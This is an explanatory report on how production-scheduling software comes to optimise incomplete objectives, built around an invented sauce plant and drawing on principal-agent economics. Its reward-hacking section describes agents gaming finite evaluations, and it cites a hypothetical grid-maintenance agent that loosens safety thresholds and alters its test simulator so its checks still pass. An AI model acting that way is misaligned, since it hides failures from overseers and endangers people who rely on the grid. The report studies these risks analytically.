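# Specifying goals for automated production decisions when stakeholders want different things

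## What production software optimises and why its goals are incomplete

Production planning and control means deciding what a plant makes, in what quantity and order, when, on which machines and with which workers, and adjusting those decisions as events occur. Managers usually split the work into layers. Planning sets quantities for the coming weeks, scheduling gives each job a machine and a time, and dispatching picks the next job when a machine becomes free. The borders between these layers are loose, so *A Unified View on Planning, Scheduling and Dispatching in Production Systems* (2014) sets out to redefine all three. Romero-Silva, Santos and Hurtado-Hernández (2022), in *A conceptual framework of the applicability of production scheduling*, describe a loop in which someone builds a schedule, monitors the plant, makes corrections and starts again.

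Software now does much of the calculating for production decisions. To search for the best decision, it needs a specified objective, which is a goal written as a formula that scores each possible decision. Stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they have a say in it, rarely have their goals in that form. They have several conflicting goals, and nobody has written all of them down.

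### One bottling line and its weekly plan

As an example, an invented plant bottles three sauces (tomato, mustard and peanut) on a single line. One planner draws up the weekly plan. Two shifts run the line 16 hours a day from Monday to Friday, or 80 hours a week. The line fills five pallets an hour, and workers need four hours to clean and reset it before each run of a sauce. The plant's customers are a supermarket chain and independent shops. A maintenance team looks after the filling machine, and a finance department monitors the money tied up in stock.

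To hand the week to an optimiser, someone must first name the decision variables, the quantities the software may choose. Here they are $x_{pt}$, the pallets of sauce $p$ to fill on day $t$; $y_{pt}$, which equals 1 if the workers set the line up for sauce $p$ on day $t$ and 0 if they do not; and $o_t$, the hours of overtime on day $t$. Two further quantities follow from these choices: $S_{pt}$, the pallets of sauce $p$ in stock at the end of day $t$, and $L_{pt}$, the backlog, meaning pallets that customers should have received by then and have not. The software looks for the plan that makes the total $Z$ as small as possible:

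$$Z = w_1\sum_{p,t} h\,S_{pt} \;+\; w_2\sum_{p,t} b\,L_{pt} \;+\; w_3\sum_{p,t} s\,y_{pt} \;+\; w_4\sum_{t} c\,o_t$$

The sign $\sum$ means "add up over all sauces and days". The letters $h$, $b$, $s$ and $c$ are the costs of holding one pallet for a day, being one pallet short for a day, doing one setup and running one hour of overtime. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each goal counts relative to the others. A formula of this form is called a weighted-sum objective.

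Constraints, the conditions every acceptable plan must meet whatever its score, complete the problem. One keeps the books on stock, with $d_{pt}$ for the pallets of sauce $p$ due to customers on day $t$:

$$S_{pt}-L_{pt} = S_{p,t-1}-L_{p,t-1}+x_{pt}-d_{pt}$$

Another keeps each day's work within the day's hours, at 0.2 hours per pallet and 4 hours per setup:

$$\sum_{p}\left(0.2\,x_{pt}+4\,y_{pt}\right)\le 16+o_t$$

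The line can also fill only the sauce for which the workers have set it up.

Published models include similar costs. *Lagrangian Dual Decision Rules for Multistage Stochastic Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) adds up the costs of holding, backlog, setup and overtime. *Relax-and-fix heuristics applied to a real-world lot-sizing and scheduling problem* (2021), which takes its case from a maker of personal care goods, adds up inventory, backorder, setup and production costs, with limits on machine time and a minimum size for each lot. *Discrete-Time MDP Modeling for Multi-Item Capacitated Lot Sizing with Stochastic Demand Timing* (2026) includes setup, processing, holding and backlog costs. None of the three includes a cost for wear on the machine or for a worker's lost evening.

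Suppose the finance department sets unit costs of €2 for holding, €20 for backlog, €300 for a setup and €60 for overtime, and the planner leaves every weight at 1. Two plans for the same 340 pallets compare as follows, where a pallet-day is one pallet for one day.

| | Three long runs | Tomato sauce in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setups | 3 (€900) | 4 (€1,200) |
| Stock | 300 pallet-days (€600) | 250 pallet-days (€500) |
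| Backlog | 20 pallet-days (€400) | none |
| Overtime | none | 4 hours (€240) |
| Score | 1,900 | 1,940 |

The software picks the three long runs, and some customers wait. This choice depends on the backlog weight. At 1.1 the two plans tie, and at any higher weight the software splits the tomato run and keeps the workers late instead. The formula also treats avoiding one setup as worth exactly 15 pallet-days of lateness, even if nobody at the plant has agreed to that rate or noticed it.

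The weights matter even more when the terms are not all in money. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, a study of planners at the chemical company Dow, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiply each term first by a scaling factor, so that a goal counted in thousands does not dominate one counted in single digits, and then by its weight.

### Specified and intended objectives

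The formula above is the plant's specified objective. The intended objective is what the people concerned want the decision to achieve, including goals nobody has written down. Misspecification is any difference between the two that can change which plan the software chooses. The formula also omits the plant's rent, but this does no harm because rent adds the same amount to every plan.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, which includes the welfare of everyone the system affects. If the sauce company wants the cheapest week and the software achieves it by giving the evening shift overtime at a day's notice, the system is directly aligned, but its formula leaves out the burden on those workers. Korinek and Balwit also describe three ways delegation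 can fail: people may misjudge what they want, they may convey it badly, or the system may turn a well-conveyed goal into the wrong actions. For a problem as small as this plant's, a standard solver can prove that no plan scores better than the one it returns, so most of the risk lies in working out the goal and writing it down.

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call that translation "goal encoding" and name three ways it goes wrong: the objective may be incomplete or inconsistent, rest on a poor proxy, or have lost its context. Their cases come from hospitals, power grids and underground exploration. Because their argument is conceptual, it can help classify faults in a factory's formula but doesn't estimate how common each one is.

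The sauce plant's goals are incomplete. The maintenance team wants to stop the line for two hours a week to change the seals on the filling machine, but both plans in the table use every staffed hour for filling or cleaning, and the formula has no term that rewards a plan for including a service slot. Goals can also be inconsistent. If finance caps Friday's closing stock at 100 pallets while the sales staff insist on at least 40 pallets of each sauce, no plan can meet both rules, because the three sauces would need at least 120 pallets. This kind of inconsistency is easy to notice because the solver returns no plan, whereas a missing term is harder to notice because the solver still returns a plan that looks sound.

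A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Suppose head office judges the plant's productivity by utilisation, the share of staffed hours during which the line is filling bottles. Both plans need 68 hours of filling. The plan with long runs takes 80 staffed hours, a utilisation of 85%, while the plan with the split run takes 84 hours, a utilisation of 81%. The plan with long runs therefore scores higher, although it delivers late and both plans produce the same amount of sauce.

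The classic target in scheduling research is makespan, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. Romero-Silva and colleagues report a shift towards minimising the number of late jobs as factories turned from productivity to customer service. This measure is also incomplete, because it counts an order one hour late the same as one a week late.

Measures of how late each order is do not account for the cost of finishing early. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) describes a system that assigns orders to production lines and workers to those lines, and that scores schedules partly by tardiness. The score did not penalise early completion, although goods finished early may take up paid storage until they ship. In one schedule, the plant could have delayed a product by up to 1,440 minutes, a full day, without changing the total score, so the score did not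 favour the cheaper start times within that day. The paper proposes a measure of adherence to the due date that penalises both late and very early completion.

Lost context means that people use the software under conditions its formula was not written for. At the sauce plant, finance set the backlog cost at €20 per pallet-day when the supermarket chain kept a week's supply in its own warehouse. The chain has since closed the warehouse, so a late pallet now means an empty shelf. If the true cost is above €22, the split tomato run is the better plan, but the software still chooses the long runs. This fault is perhaps the hardest to catch, because the number was right when finance entered it.

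More computing power does not fix these problems. Xiao and colleagues argue that a stronger optimiser working on a misaligned problem finds a more polished version of a flawed answer. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists the mismatch between narrow mathematical targets and real priorities as an open problem in the field, and warns that the resulting errors can go unnoticed until they are serious.

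### Why nobody can simply write the right formula

If the formula is wrong, asking the people at the plant for the right one often fails, and Dixit and colleagues give five reasons why.

Some costs are hidden, such as the wear and lost reliability that come from running a machine hard, and hardly anyone can put a price on one more hour of it. Planners also allow for uncertainty that the model leaves out. The sauce planner keeps spare mustard because the supermarket's forecasts run low, but a formula given a single demand figure per day counts spare mustard only as a cost. According to Romero-Silva and colleagues, most commercial scheduling packages solve a problem in which all the data are known and nothing changes. It may also be unclear how competing goals such as cost, throughput, flexibility and customer satisfaction rank against one another. Decisions at one plant affect others in the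 supply chain, so a weekly schedule that makes sense for the bottling line may leave a sister plant short of tomato sauce for its ready meals. Sometimes the information the model needs is missing because nobody documented it.

These obstacles need different remedies. A company can rebuild lost documentation, measure wear over some years, and model uncertain demand if it accepts a harder calculation, but unclear priorities require a decision. If finance and sales staff have never agreed how much lateness to accept to avoid a setup, an analyst has no existing figure to find, and somebody has to choose one. Xiao and colleagues raise a related point about hospitals, where patients, clinicians, institutions and payers may want different things from the same system. They ask developers to be open about whose priorities the objective encodes.

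Dixit and colleagues state the five reasons as background to their study and do not test them one by one. Interviews by Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, lend them some independent support. The 15 interviewees, all in the United States and six of them doctoral students, had each completed at least one real-world optimisation project. Only one gave manufacturing as their field. The interviews lasted 44 minutes on average and covered one or two past projects each. Clients' first descriptions of the problem were often vague and sometimes contradictory, and business leaders, engineers and end users each knew only part of what the modeller needed to know. One transport analyst said that "something was not included in the model" in 99% of projects, though this was a figure of speech rather than a measurement. The gaps came to light when modellers showed people a draft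 solution and they objected to it by citing rules they had never mentioned.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s. Tacit knowledge differs from knowledge that nobody has bothered to record. If asked the right question, the sauce planner could say at once that peanut sauce always runs last, but she could not explain how she can tell from the tone of an email that an "urgent" order can wait two days. Korinek and Balwit likewise observe that people understand many of their goals intuitively, find them hard to express, and weigh them against each other without noticing.

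How much each goal matters seems harder to put into words than the goals are. When Dixit and colleagues interviewed a planner, they found it fairly easy to list what planners care about, but how far planners put one item ahead of another stayed unclear. For the sauce plant, this suggests that an afternoon of interviews might well supply the missing terms of the formula, but probably not the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$.

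### Goals held in constraints, settings and habits

A goal that has no term in the formula may still shape the plan if people have written it as a constraint. Some constraints are physical limits, such as a line that can fill only one sauce at a time, but others are rules that serve a goal. The peanut sauce runs last to protect customers with allergies, since the weekend's deep clean removes every trace of it before Monday. A minimum run of 40 pallets spares the workers from cleaning the line twice in a shift. The planning model of Dixit and colleagues has several rules like these. It takes the order of products from a longer-range plan that already considered the cost of switching between them, and it sets a minimum length for each run so that no product drops out of a cycle. Planners there also keep stock within preferred ranges, and one planner said they never explicitly work out what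 holding the stock costs.

Rules are attractive because people can state them, check them and agree on them without pricing anything. But the software will not break a constraint however large the saving, so a preference written as a rule in effect gets unlimited weight. Once the person who wrote the rule has left, nobody may remember that it was a preference. Even the 80 hours in the sauce plant's formula are partly a choice. Drawing on long consulting experience in Australasia, Portougal and Robb (2000) observe in *Production Scheduling Theory* that capacity is seldom fixed and that managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy.

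Settings can introduce goals that nobody chose. If the sauce plant's software came with a one-week planning horizon, the calculation ignores demand after Friday. Stock left on Friday evening then counts as a cost with no benefit, so the optimiser will tend to run it down. If the installer left the solver set to stop within 3% of the best possible score, it may return either plan in the table, since their scores are about 2% apart. Whether customers wait or workers stay late then depends on which plan the search reaches first.

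Anything the software's goals leave out depends on the planner's habits. Each week she trims the software's plan to give the maintenance team its two hours, and only that routine brings the plant's interest in a reliable machine into the decision. If the company begins to release plans without her, the maintenance team will lose those hours without anyone having decided that it should. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners may also habitually favour products with a high return per unit, push for throughput, or limit how many products each site makes to keep plans simple. The paper's planning case is synthetic, so these habits are plausible rather than observed.

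Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) describe a real example from a related industry in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*. They worked with a Canadian forestry company that uses software to plan log-truck trips. Planners there rarely carry out the computed plan unchanged. They first adjust it to unwritten rules about which vehicles, places and times go together, and those rules change with the seasons. Planners seldom have the modelling skills to update the software, so they keep making the corrections by hand. Abdellaoui and colleagues distinguish these recurring corrections from one-off responses to a closed road or a broken truck, which don't reveal a missing rule. They also warn against assuming that every correction is sound, because planners make changes locally and in a hurry, without a view of the whole plan, and the results vary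 between planners.

This report uses evidence from log trucks because comparable records from factories are scarce. Dixit and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had used this kind of inference on real production plans to recover expert planners' goals. The following sections therefore discuss manufacturing first, and turn to warehouses, shops and delivery fleets where they provide better evidence on the same question.

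## Formal models of what happens when a goal is left out

The sauce plant's formula has no term for servicing the filling machine, and the plans it scores highest leave no time for servicing. Formal models help show whether this problem is specific to one plant or follows from general assumptions, and how large the loss can grow. The models contain no factory data, so they cannot show how often real plants meet those assumptions.

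### Ninety hours and three goals

Suppose a manager has 90 working hours a week to divide among output ($x_1$), maintenance ($x_2$) and worker training ($x_3$). The true value of a week, meaning its score on the intended objective, is the sum of the square roots of the hours:

$$U=\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}+\sqrt{x_3}$$

Square roots give diminishing returns. The first hour of training adds 1 to the total, and the thirtieth adds only 0.09. The best plan is therefore an equal split, which gives a total of 16.43.

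The manager now gives the job to an optimiser but specifies only output and maintenance, so its objective is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$. Training takes time without raising this objective, so the optimiser allocates 45 hours to output, 45 to maintenance and none to training. Compared with the equal split, its score rises 22%, from 10.95 to 13.42, while true value falls 18%, from 16.43 to 13.42. A manager who looks only at the score would not see this loss.

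The damage may take a while to appear. Suppose the plant starts with far too much training and the optimiser shifts the hours gradually.

| Hours of output / maintenance / training | Software's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 70 | 6.32 | 14.69 |
| 20 / 20 / 50 | 8.94 | 16.02 |
| 30 / 30 / 30 | 10.95 | 16.43 |
| 40 / 40 / 10 | 12.65 | 15.81 |
| 45 / 45 / 0 | 13.42 | 13.42 |

Both numbers rise until the hours are split equally, so a trial that ended there would make the objective look sound. Taking the next 20 hours from training lowers true value by 0.62, and taking the last 10 lowers it by another 2.39, which leaves the plant worse off than before it installed the software.

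### The general model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when this pattern must occur. Their model has one person, the principal, who cares about $L$ attributes of the world. Conflicts between several parties need other models, which the next section covers. True value $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ of the world is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the plant has used up its resources, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ also has a lowest possible level, $b_i$.

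The principal can list only $J$ of the $L$ attributes in the specified objective, where $J < L$. The optimiser starts from the present state and changes it step by step within the resource limit, and its score eventually approaches the highest possible. The results do not depend on how it searches. In the ninety-hour plant, $L$ is 3, $J$ is 2, $C$ is the total hours minus 90, and the lowest level of training is zero hours.

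Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the goal they specify lists only the first two. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, and optimising only the two listed attributes gives 14.14. The arithmetic is the same as for the ninety-hour plant.

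Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any training hours were left, for example, the optimiser could still raise its score by moving a few minutes from training to output, so the process would not yet have settled.

An attribute at its lowest level may still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not, and the loss becomes arbitrarily large. Pick any level of true value $u$, however low. The optimiser is certain to push true value below $u$ if two conditions hold:

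- The states that are possible and worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. This must be true for every choice of $u$.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough, meaning that its lowest level $b_i$ lies below some threshold that depends on $u$.

The proof extends the argument about moving a few minutes. Compactness guarantees that, among all the states worth at least $u$, one has the highest score on the listed goals. From there, the optimiser can raise its score by taking a little more from an unlisted attribute and giving it to a listed one. No state worth at least $u$ has a higher score, so the new state must be worth less than $u$. An optimiser that keeps approaching the highest possible score must therefore eventually move to states worth less than $u$.

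Compactness fails when the principal would keep trading one attribute for another at the same rate indefinitely. If true value were the total number of hours, 45/45/0 would be worth 90, the same as 30/30/30, and leaving out training would lose no value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look at what they call sensitivity, the true value that an attribute adds per unit of resource spent on it. Compactness holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that total value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes and that increasing an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. Many factory goals probably have falling sensitivity, since a third service of the same machine in one week achieves little.

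### When the loss has no limit

With square roots, the loss in the ninety-hour plant stops at 18%, because training cannot fall below zero hours and a week without training is still worth 13.42. The plant therefore does not meet the condition on how far an attribute can fall.

Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms changes this. True value becomes $\ln x_1+\ln x_2+\ln x_3$, and the equal split, still the best plan, scores 10.20. If the optimiser leaves one hour of training, true value is 7.59. At a hundredth of an hour it is 3.01, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.30. True value therefore has no lower bound as the training hours approach zero, while the software's own score rises by at most 0.81 from its level at the equal split.

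Which curve is more realistic depends on the goal. A refresher course resembles the square root, because a plant can go without it for a week at a time with little harm. The induction that teaches new workers to stop a jammed machine safely is closer to the logarithm, because dropping it entirely may do more harm than any extra output could make up for. The optimiser treats both the same way because its formula includes neither.

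### Floors, impact limits and updated objectives

The simplest remedy is a floor, a constraint that reserves a minimum for the missing goal. If the manager requires at least 20 hours of training, the optimiser splits the hours 35/35/20. This plan is worth 16.30, or 99% of the best plan's value. With logarithms it scores 10.11, compared with 10.20 for the best plan, so the floor also prevents the unlimited loss.

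A floor does not need to be accurate. In the square-root plant, any floor between 10 and 54 hours preserves at least 96% of the best value. This is useful because Dixit and colleagues found that planners can list what they care about more easily than they can say how much each item counts. The manager still has to know that training matters to set a floor for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a broader remedy that needs no separate floor for each goal. The optimiser must leave every unlisted attribute at its present level. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided the objective values the listed attributes correctly. From 50/10/30, for example, it would move to 30/30/30 and raise true value from 15.71 to 16.43. It could not improve on 10/10/70, because it may not reduce the excess training. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown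 set of attributes. Scheduling software, for example, can hold training hours constant only if someone records them.

Another remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals the principal looks at the state of the world, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately, because it might ruin training for a trivial gain in output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which takes from unlisted attributes only what it can use to improve listed ones.

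Under that assumption, the principal should list the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. With 10 hours on output, 10 on maintenance and 70 on training, an extra hour is worth about 0.16 in output or maintenance and 0.06 in training, so the manager should list output and maintenance. At 30 hours each, the three sensitivities are equal, and the manager has to stop the optimiser or change the objective. The method guarantees improvement only if the optimiser moves slowly enough for the manager to review it before the ranking of sensitivities changes.

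Combining the two methods is certain to reach the best plan, though neither is certain to do so alone. At each review the principal lists the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. Starting from 10/10/70, the manager could freeze maintenance and let the software balance output against training, which gives 40/10/40. Balancing maintenance against output then gives 25/25/40, and the next round gives 32.5/25/32.5. True value rises from 14.69 to 15.81, then 16.32, then 16.40, and further rounds approach the maximum.

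These results assume the principal can compare all the attributes at every review, even though the objective can include only a few. This is plausible for a manager who knows about training but lacks a good formula for it. It is much less plausible for a goal that nobody has noticed, which is one reason to ask the people affected.

A manager can also limit how hard the software optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a system that is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. They prove that, even if the designer conveys very little about the true goal, some combination of objective and penalty strength will do better than the starting behaviour. In the table above, stopping at 20/20/50 or 30/30/30 likewise beats both ends. But the theorem only proves that a good setting exists, and the manager can't use the software's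 own score to decide where to stop, because it rises all the way down the table.

### Precedents from the economics of work

Economists studied the same problem in people decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who pays a worker for several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. In one example, workers paid by the piece may raise volume at the expense of quality if quality is hard to measure. In another, inspectors ensure quality, but the workers may instead neglect or misuse the machines.

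In their model, the worker chooses a list of efforts $t$ and receives a fixed wage plus bonuses at rates $\alpha$ on measured results. The employer sets $\alpha$ to make the joint gain as large as possible:

$$B(t)-c(t)-\tfrac12\,\rho\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here $B$ is the benefit to the employer and $c$ is the cost of effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of tying pay to imprecise measurements, which grows with the measurement error $\Sigma$ and the worker's dislike of risk, $\rho$. The employer also has to accept that the worker will choose the efforts that suit them best under those bonuses.

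If a worker finds effort equally burdensome on every task, a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder maintenance is to measure, the weaker the case for a bonus on output, and the best contract may be a fixed wage. This result surprised economists less than it might have, because firms already paid fixed wages far more often than earlier theory predicted.

The advice to weaken incentives does not carry over directly to an optimiser. Fixed pay works only if people do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus, whereas an optimiser allocates no time to a goal outside its formula. If the manager halves the weights on both output and maintenance, the ninety-hour plan remains 45/45/0, because the same plan still scores highest. Lowering the weights on other goals helps when the formula includes at least a rough measure of the neglected one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield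 (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose designers may have to reward speed less than they could, so that an unreliable measure of cooperative driving still has some effect.

Two other ideas from Holmstrom and Milgrom apply better here. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as substitutes for incentives when performance is hard to measure, which supports the use of floors. They also recommend assigning easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The ninety-hour plant could put a training officer in charge of 30 hours and let the software divide only the other 60. This produces the equal split, even though the software still has no information about training.

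Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a specified objective with a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some conditions are impossible to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

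They argue that designers of reward functions face the same obstacles. A reward function is the specified objective in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a numerical score. They conclude that misspecification is normal and that designers should plan for it instead of treating it as a mistake.

Contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps in them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because anyone who broke it would be blamed or have to pay for it. A robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks the vase over. The sauce planner supplies this kind of unwritten term when she cuts each plan to leave time for servicing the machine.

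Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also question general rules such as "minimise impact". If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need at once, breaking the vase may be right. Similarly, when a factory gets a new filling machine, a rule that keeps training at last month's level prevents the operators from learning to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a community would consider wrong, but this is a research programme without a tested method. They also suggest scoring a system on the wider results of its work. A scheduler could be scored on yearly profit as well as weekly cost, although yearly profit is known too late to guide weekly decisions.

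### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the designer intended. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economics of multitask work to AI agents. They assume that quality has $N$ dimensions, that evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to evaluation and that its resources are limited. They add a behavioural assumption: the agent acts as if it had partly absorbed the true goal. If $w_i$ is the true weight of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, the agent uses the weight

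$$\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$$

for a measured dimension and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an unmeasured one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the evaluation drives behaviour.

They prove that, with diminishing returns, the agent never gives an unmeasured dimension more effort than the ideal plan would, and true value is always below its best level. They call this an equilibrium because it is the agent's best response to the evaluation and persists until the evaluation or the agent changes. In the ninety-hour plant with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and all other weights at 1, the agent chooses 40/40/10, which is worth 15.81. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the plan approaches 45/45/0. A conventional solver is at that extreme, while software that has learned from good planners might have a lower $\lambda$.

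Wang and Huang also predict which goals will be neglected, using an index that divides the agent's weight for each dimension by its true weight. They claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. The ninety-hour plant is a counterexample. If output and maintenance each have an evaluation weight of 0.9, each has an index of 0.95, yet the agent gives each 39.5 hours, well above the ideal 30. Whether a goal gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other goals. The index can still help a manager who doesn't treat 1 as the cutoff to spot the goals most at risk.

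Wang and Huang consider agents that use several software tools. They assume that pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality, such as whether the output of one suits the input of the next. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and twenty create at least 210. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools therefore covers a shrinking share of these dimensions as tools are added. This is relevant to a company that connects its scheduler to purchasing, staffing and maintenance systems, because it has to check the connections as well as the systems themselves.

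Wang and Huang conclude from this that harm grows without bound, but their proof does not support it, because it relies on their earlier result, which shows only that the loss is above zero. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable goals with square-root returns, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the evaluation covers one goal at its true weight. The loss is then 0.5%, compared with 3.8% when the evaluation covers two goals out of three, because the agent's own concern for the 99 unmeasured goals outweighs the distortion. A solver has no such concern, and its loss does grow as the listed share shrinks. Wang and Huang suggest experiments to test the theory but run none, and they conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would undermine the evaluation itself.

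### Physical limits, safety rules and people who intervene

A production manager might object that these models don't describe a factory, because a machine can only wear out so far, the law sets minimum standards, and a supervisor will step in if a plan looks absurd.

Physical limits cap the loss. They stop unlisted attributes from falling far enough to meet the theorem's condition, so its result about unlimited loss no longer applies. The optimiser still drives unlisted attributes to their lowest level, and the resulting loss can be large. If the manager of the ninety-hour plant lists only output, the optimiser chooses 90/0/0, worth 9.49, and the plant loses 42% of its value. Limited resources also cause the problem, since a plant with unlimited hours would not need to take any from training.

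Marklund and colleagues show that capping value does not by itself remove the danger. In their model, true value always lies between −1 and 1, and an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold. This threshold is no higher than the value a harmless but uninformed system would achieve. They calculate the least information about the true goal that a designer must supply to keep a highly capable optimiser above the threshold. The less likely it is that any particular outcome can be brought about, the more information the designer must supply, because they must then specify which of many alternatives are acceptable.

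For a factory, the result depends heavily on how much the software can do. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01. If even the most reliably achievable outcome is possible only once in a million situations, the formula requires at least 2.3 million bits. If one familiar outcome, such as an ordinary production week, is nearly always possible, the minimum drops to 2.3 bits and the theorem is no real obstacle. A weekly scheduler with a fixed set of choices is closer to the second case. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. That assumption fits a plant poorly, because a manager who knows what 20 hours of training achieve can make a good guess about 25 hours.

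Safety rules protect the goals they cover by setting a minimum. The optimiser will tend to meet the legal minimum exactly, so a plant whose planners used to keep a margin above it may lose that margin. Goals without a rule remain unprotected. Suppose the manager has 120 hours and a fourth goal, process improvement, which, like training, is missing from the formula. If a rule requires at least 20 hours of training, the optimiser allocates 50 hours to each of the two goals in the formula, 20 to training and none to process improvement.

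A rule also has to be one that the software cannot change. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A scheduler that can only propose job times cannot do this, but software with permission to edit machine settings or inspection limits might.

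When people intervene, the objective no longer stays fixed, and the factory becomes more like the model with regular updates. Intervention helps only if people notice the problem in time, know what is missing and have the authority to change the plan. In the ninety-hour plant, cutting training from 30 hours to 25 lowers true value by 0.2%, which no supervisor would notice amid normal weekly variation. The effects of poor training may also take months to appear, while the software issues a new plan every Monday. For judging how well people correct such plans in practice, records of overrides are better evidence than any of these models.

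## Formal models of combining several parties' goals

Suppose the sauce plant's finance department, customers and workers have each explained exactly what they want, and the planner has written it all down. The software still can't choose a plan, because finance wants long runs, customers want short ones, and knowing this doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. The plant needs a rule for combining their goals. Economists and mathematicians have studied such rules since the 1950s. Their results show what each rule assumes, but not which one a factory should use.

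### Ruling out bad plans

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no possible plan dominates it, so nobody can improve it on one goal without making it worse on another. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls the set of scores of all Pareto-efficient plans the Pareto front.

Of the two weekly plans compared earlier, the one with three long runs needs one fewer setup and no overtime, while the one that splits the tomato run results in less stock and no late pallets, so neither dominates the other. The plan with three long runs would dominate a third plan with the same setups, stock and overtime but 30 pallet-days of backlog instead of 20, so the planner could discard that third plan without consulting anyone.

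Pareto efficiency does not rank the two remaining plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that ranking options only where everyone agrees gives a consistent but often incomplete ranking. An efficient plan may also be harsh. If only one plan gives finance its lowest possible cost, that plan is efficient no matter how many evenings it takes from the workers. Efficiency also depends on which plans people compare, so a plan can be efficient among three drafts and still be worse on every goal than a fourth that nobody drew up.

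### A compromise that no weights select

The usual way to choose among efficient plans is the weighted sum, but it can miss some of them entirely. Suppose three plans have these scores for cost and lateness, where lower is better: A has (1, 10), B has (6, 6) and C has (10, 1). None of them dominates another, so all three are Pareto-efficient. Give cost a weight of $w$, between 0 and 1, and lateness the remaining $1-w$. The weighted sums are:

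$$A:\; w+10(1-w)=10-9w$$
$$B:\; 6w+6(1-w)=6$$
$$C:\; 10w+(1-w)=1+9w$$

B has a lower sum than A only if $w$ is below 4/9, and a lower sum than C only if $w$ is above 5/9. No value of $w$ meets both conditions, so no weights select B. A manager who tries different weights will see the software switch from C to A as $w$ passes one half, and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

Minimising the worse of the two scores does select B, whose worse score is 6 while A and C each have a 10. The general form of this rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, also has weights. It minimises

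$$\max\{\,w(f_1-z_1),\;(1-w)(f_2-z_2)\,\}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are a plan's two scores and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the best achievable scores on each goal taken separately, here 1 and 1. B wins for any $w$ between about 0.36 and 0.64.

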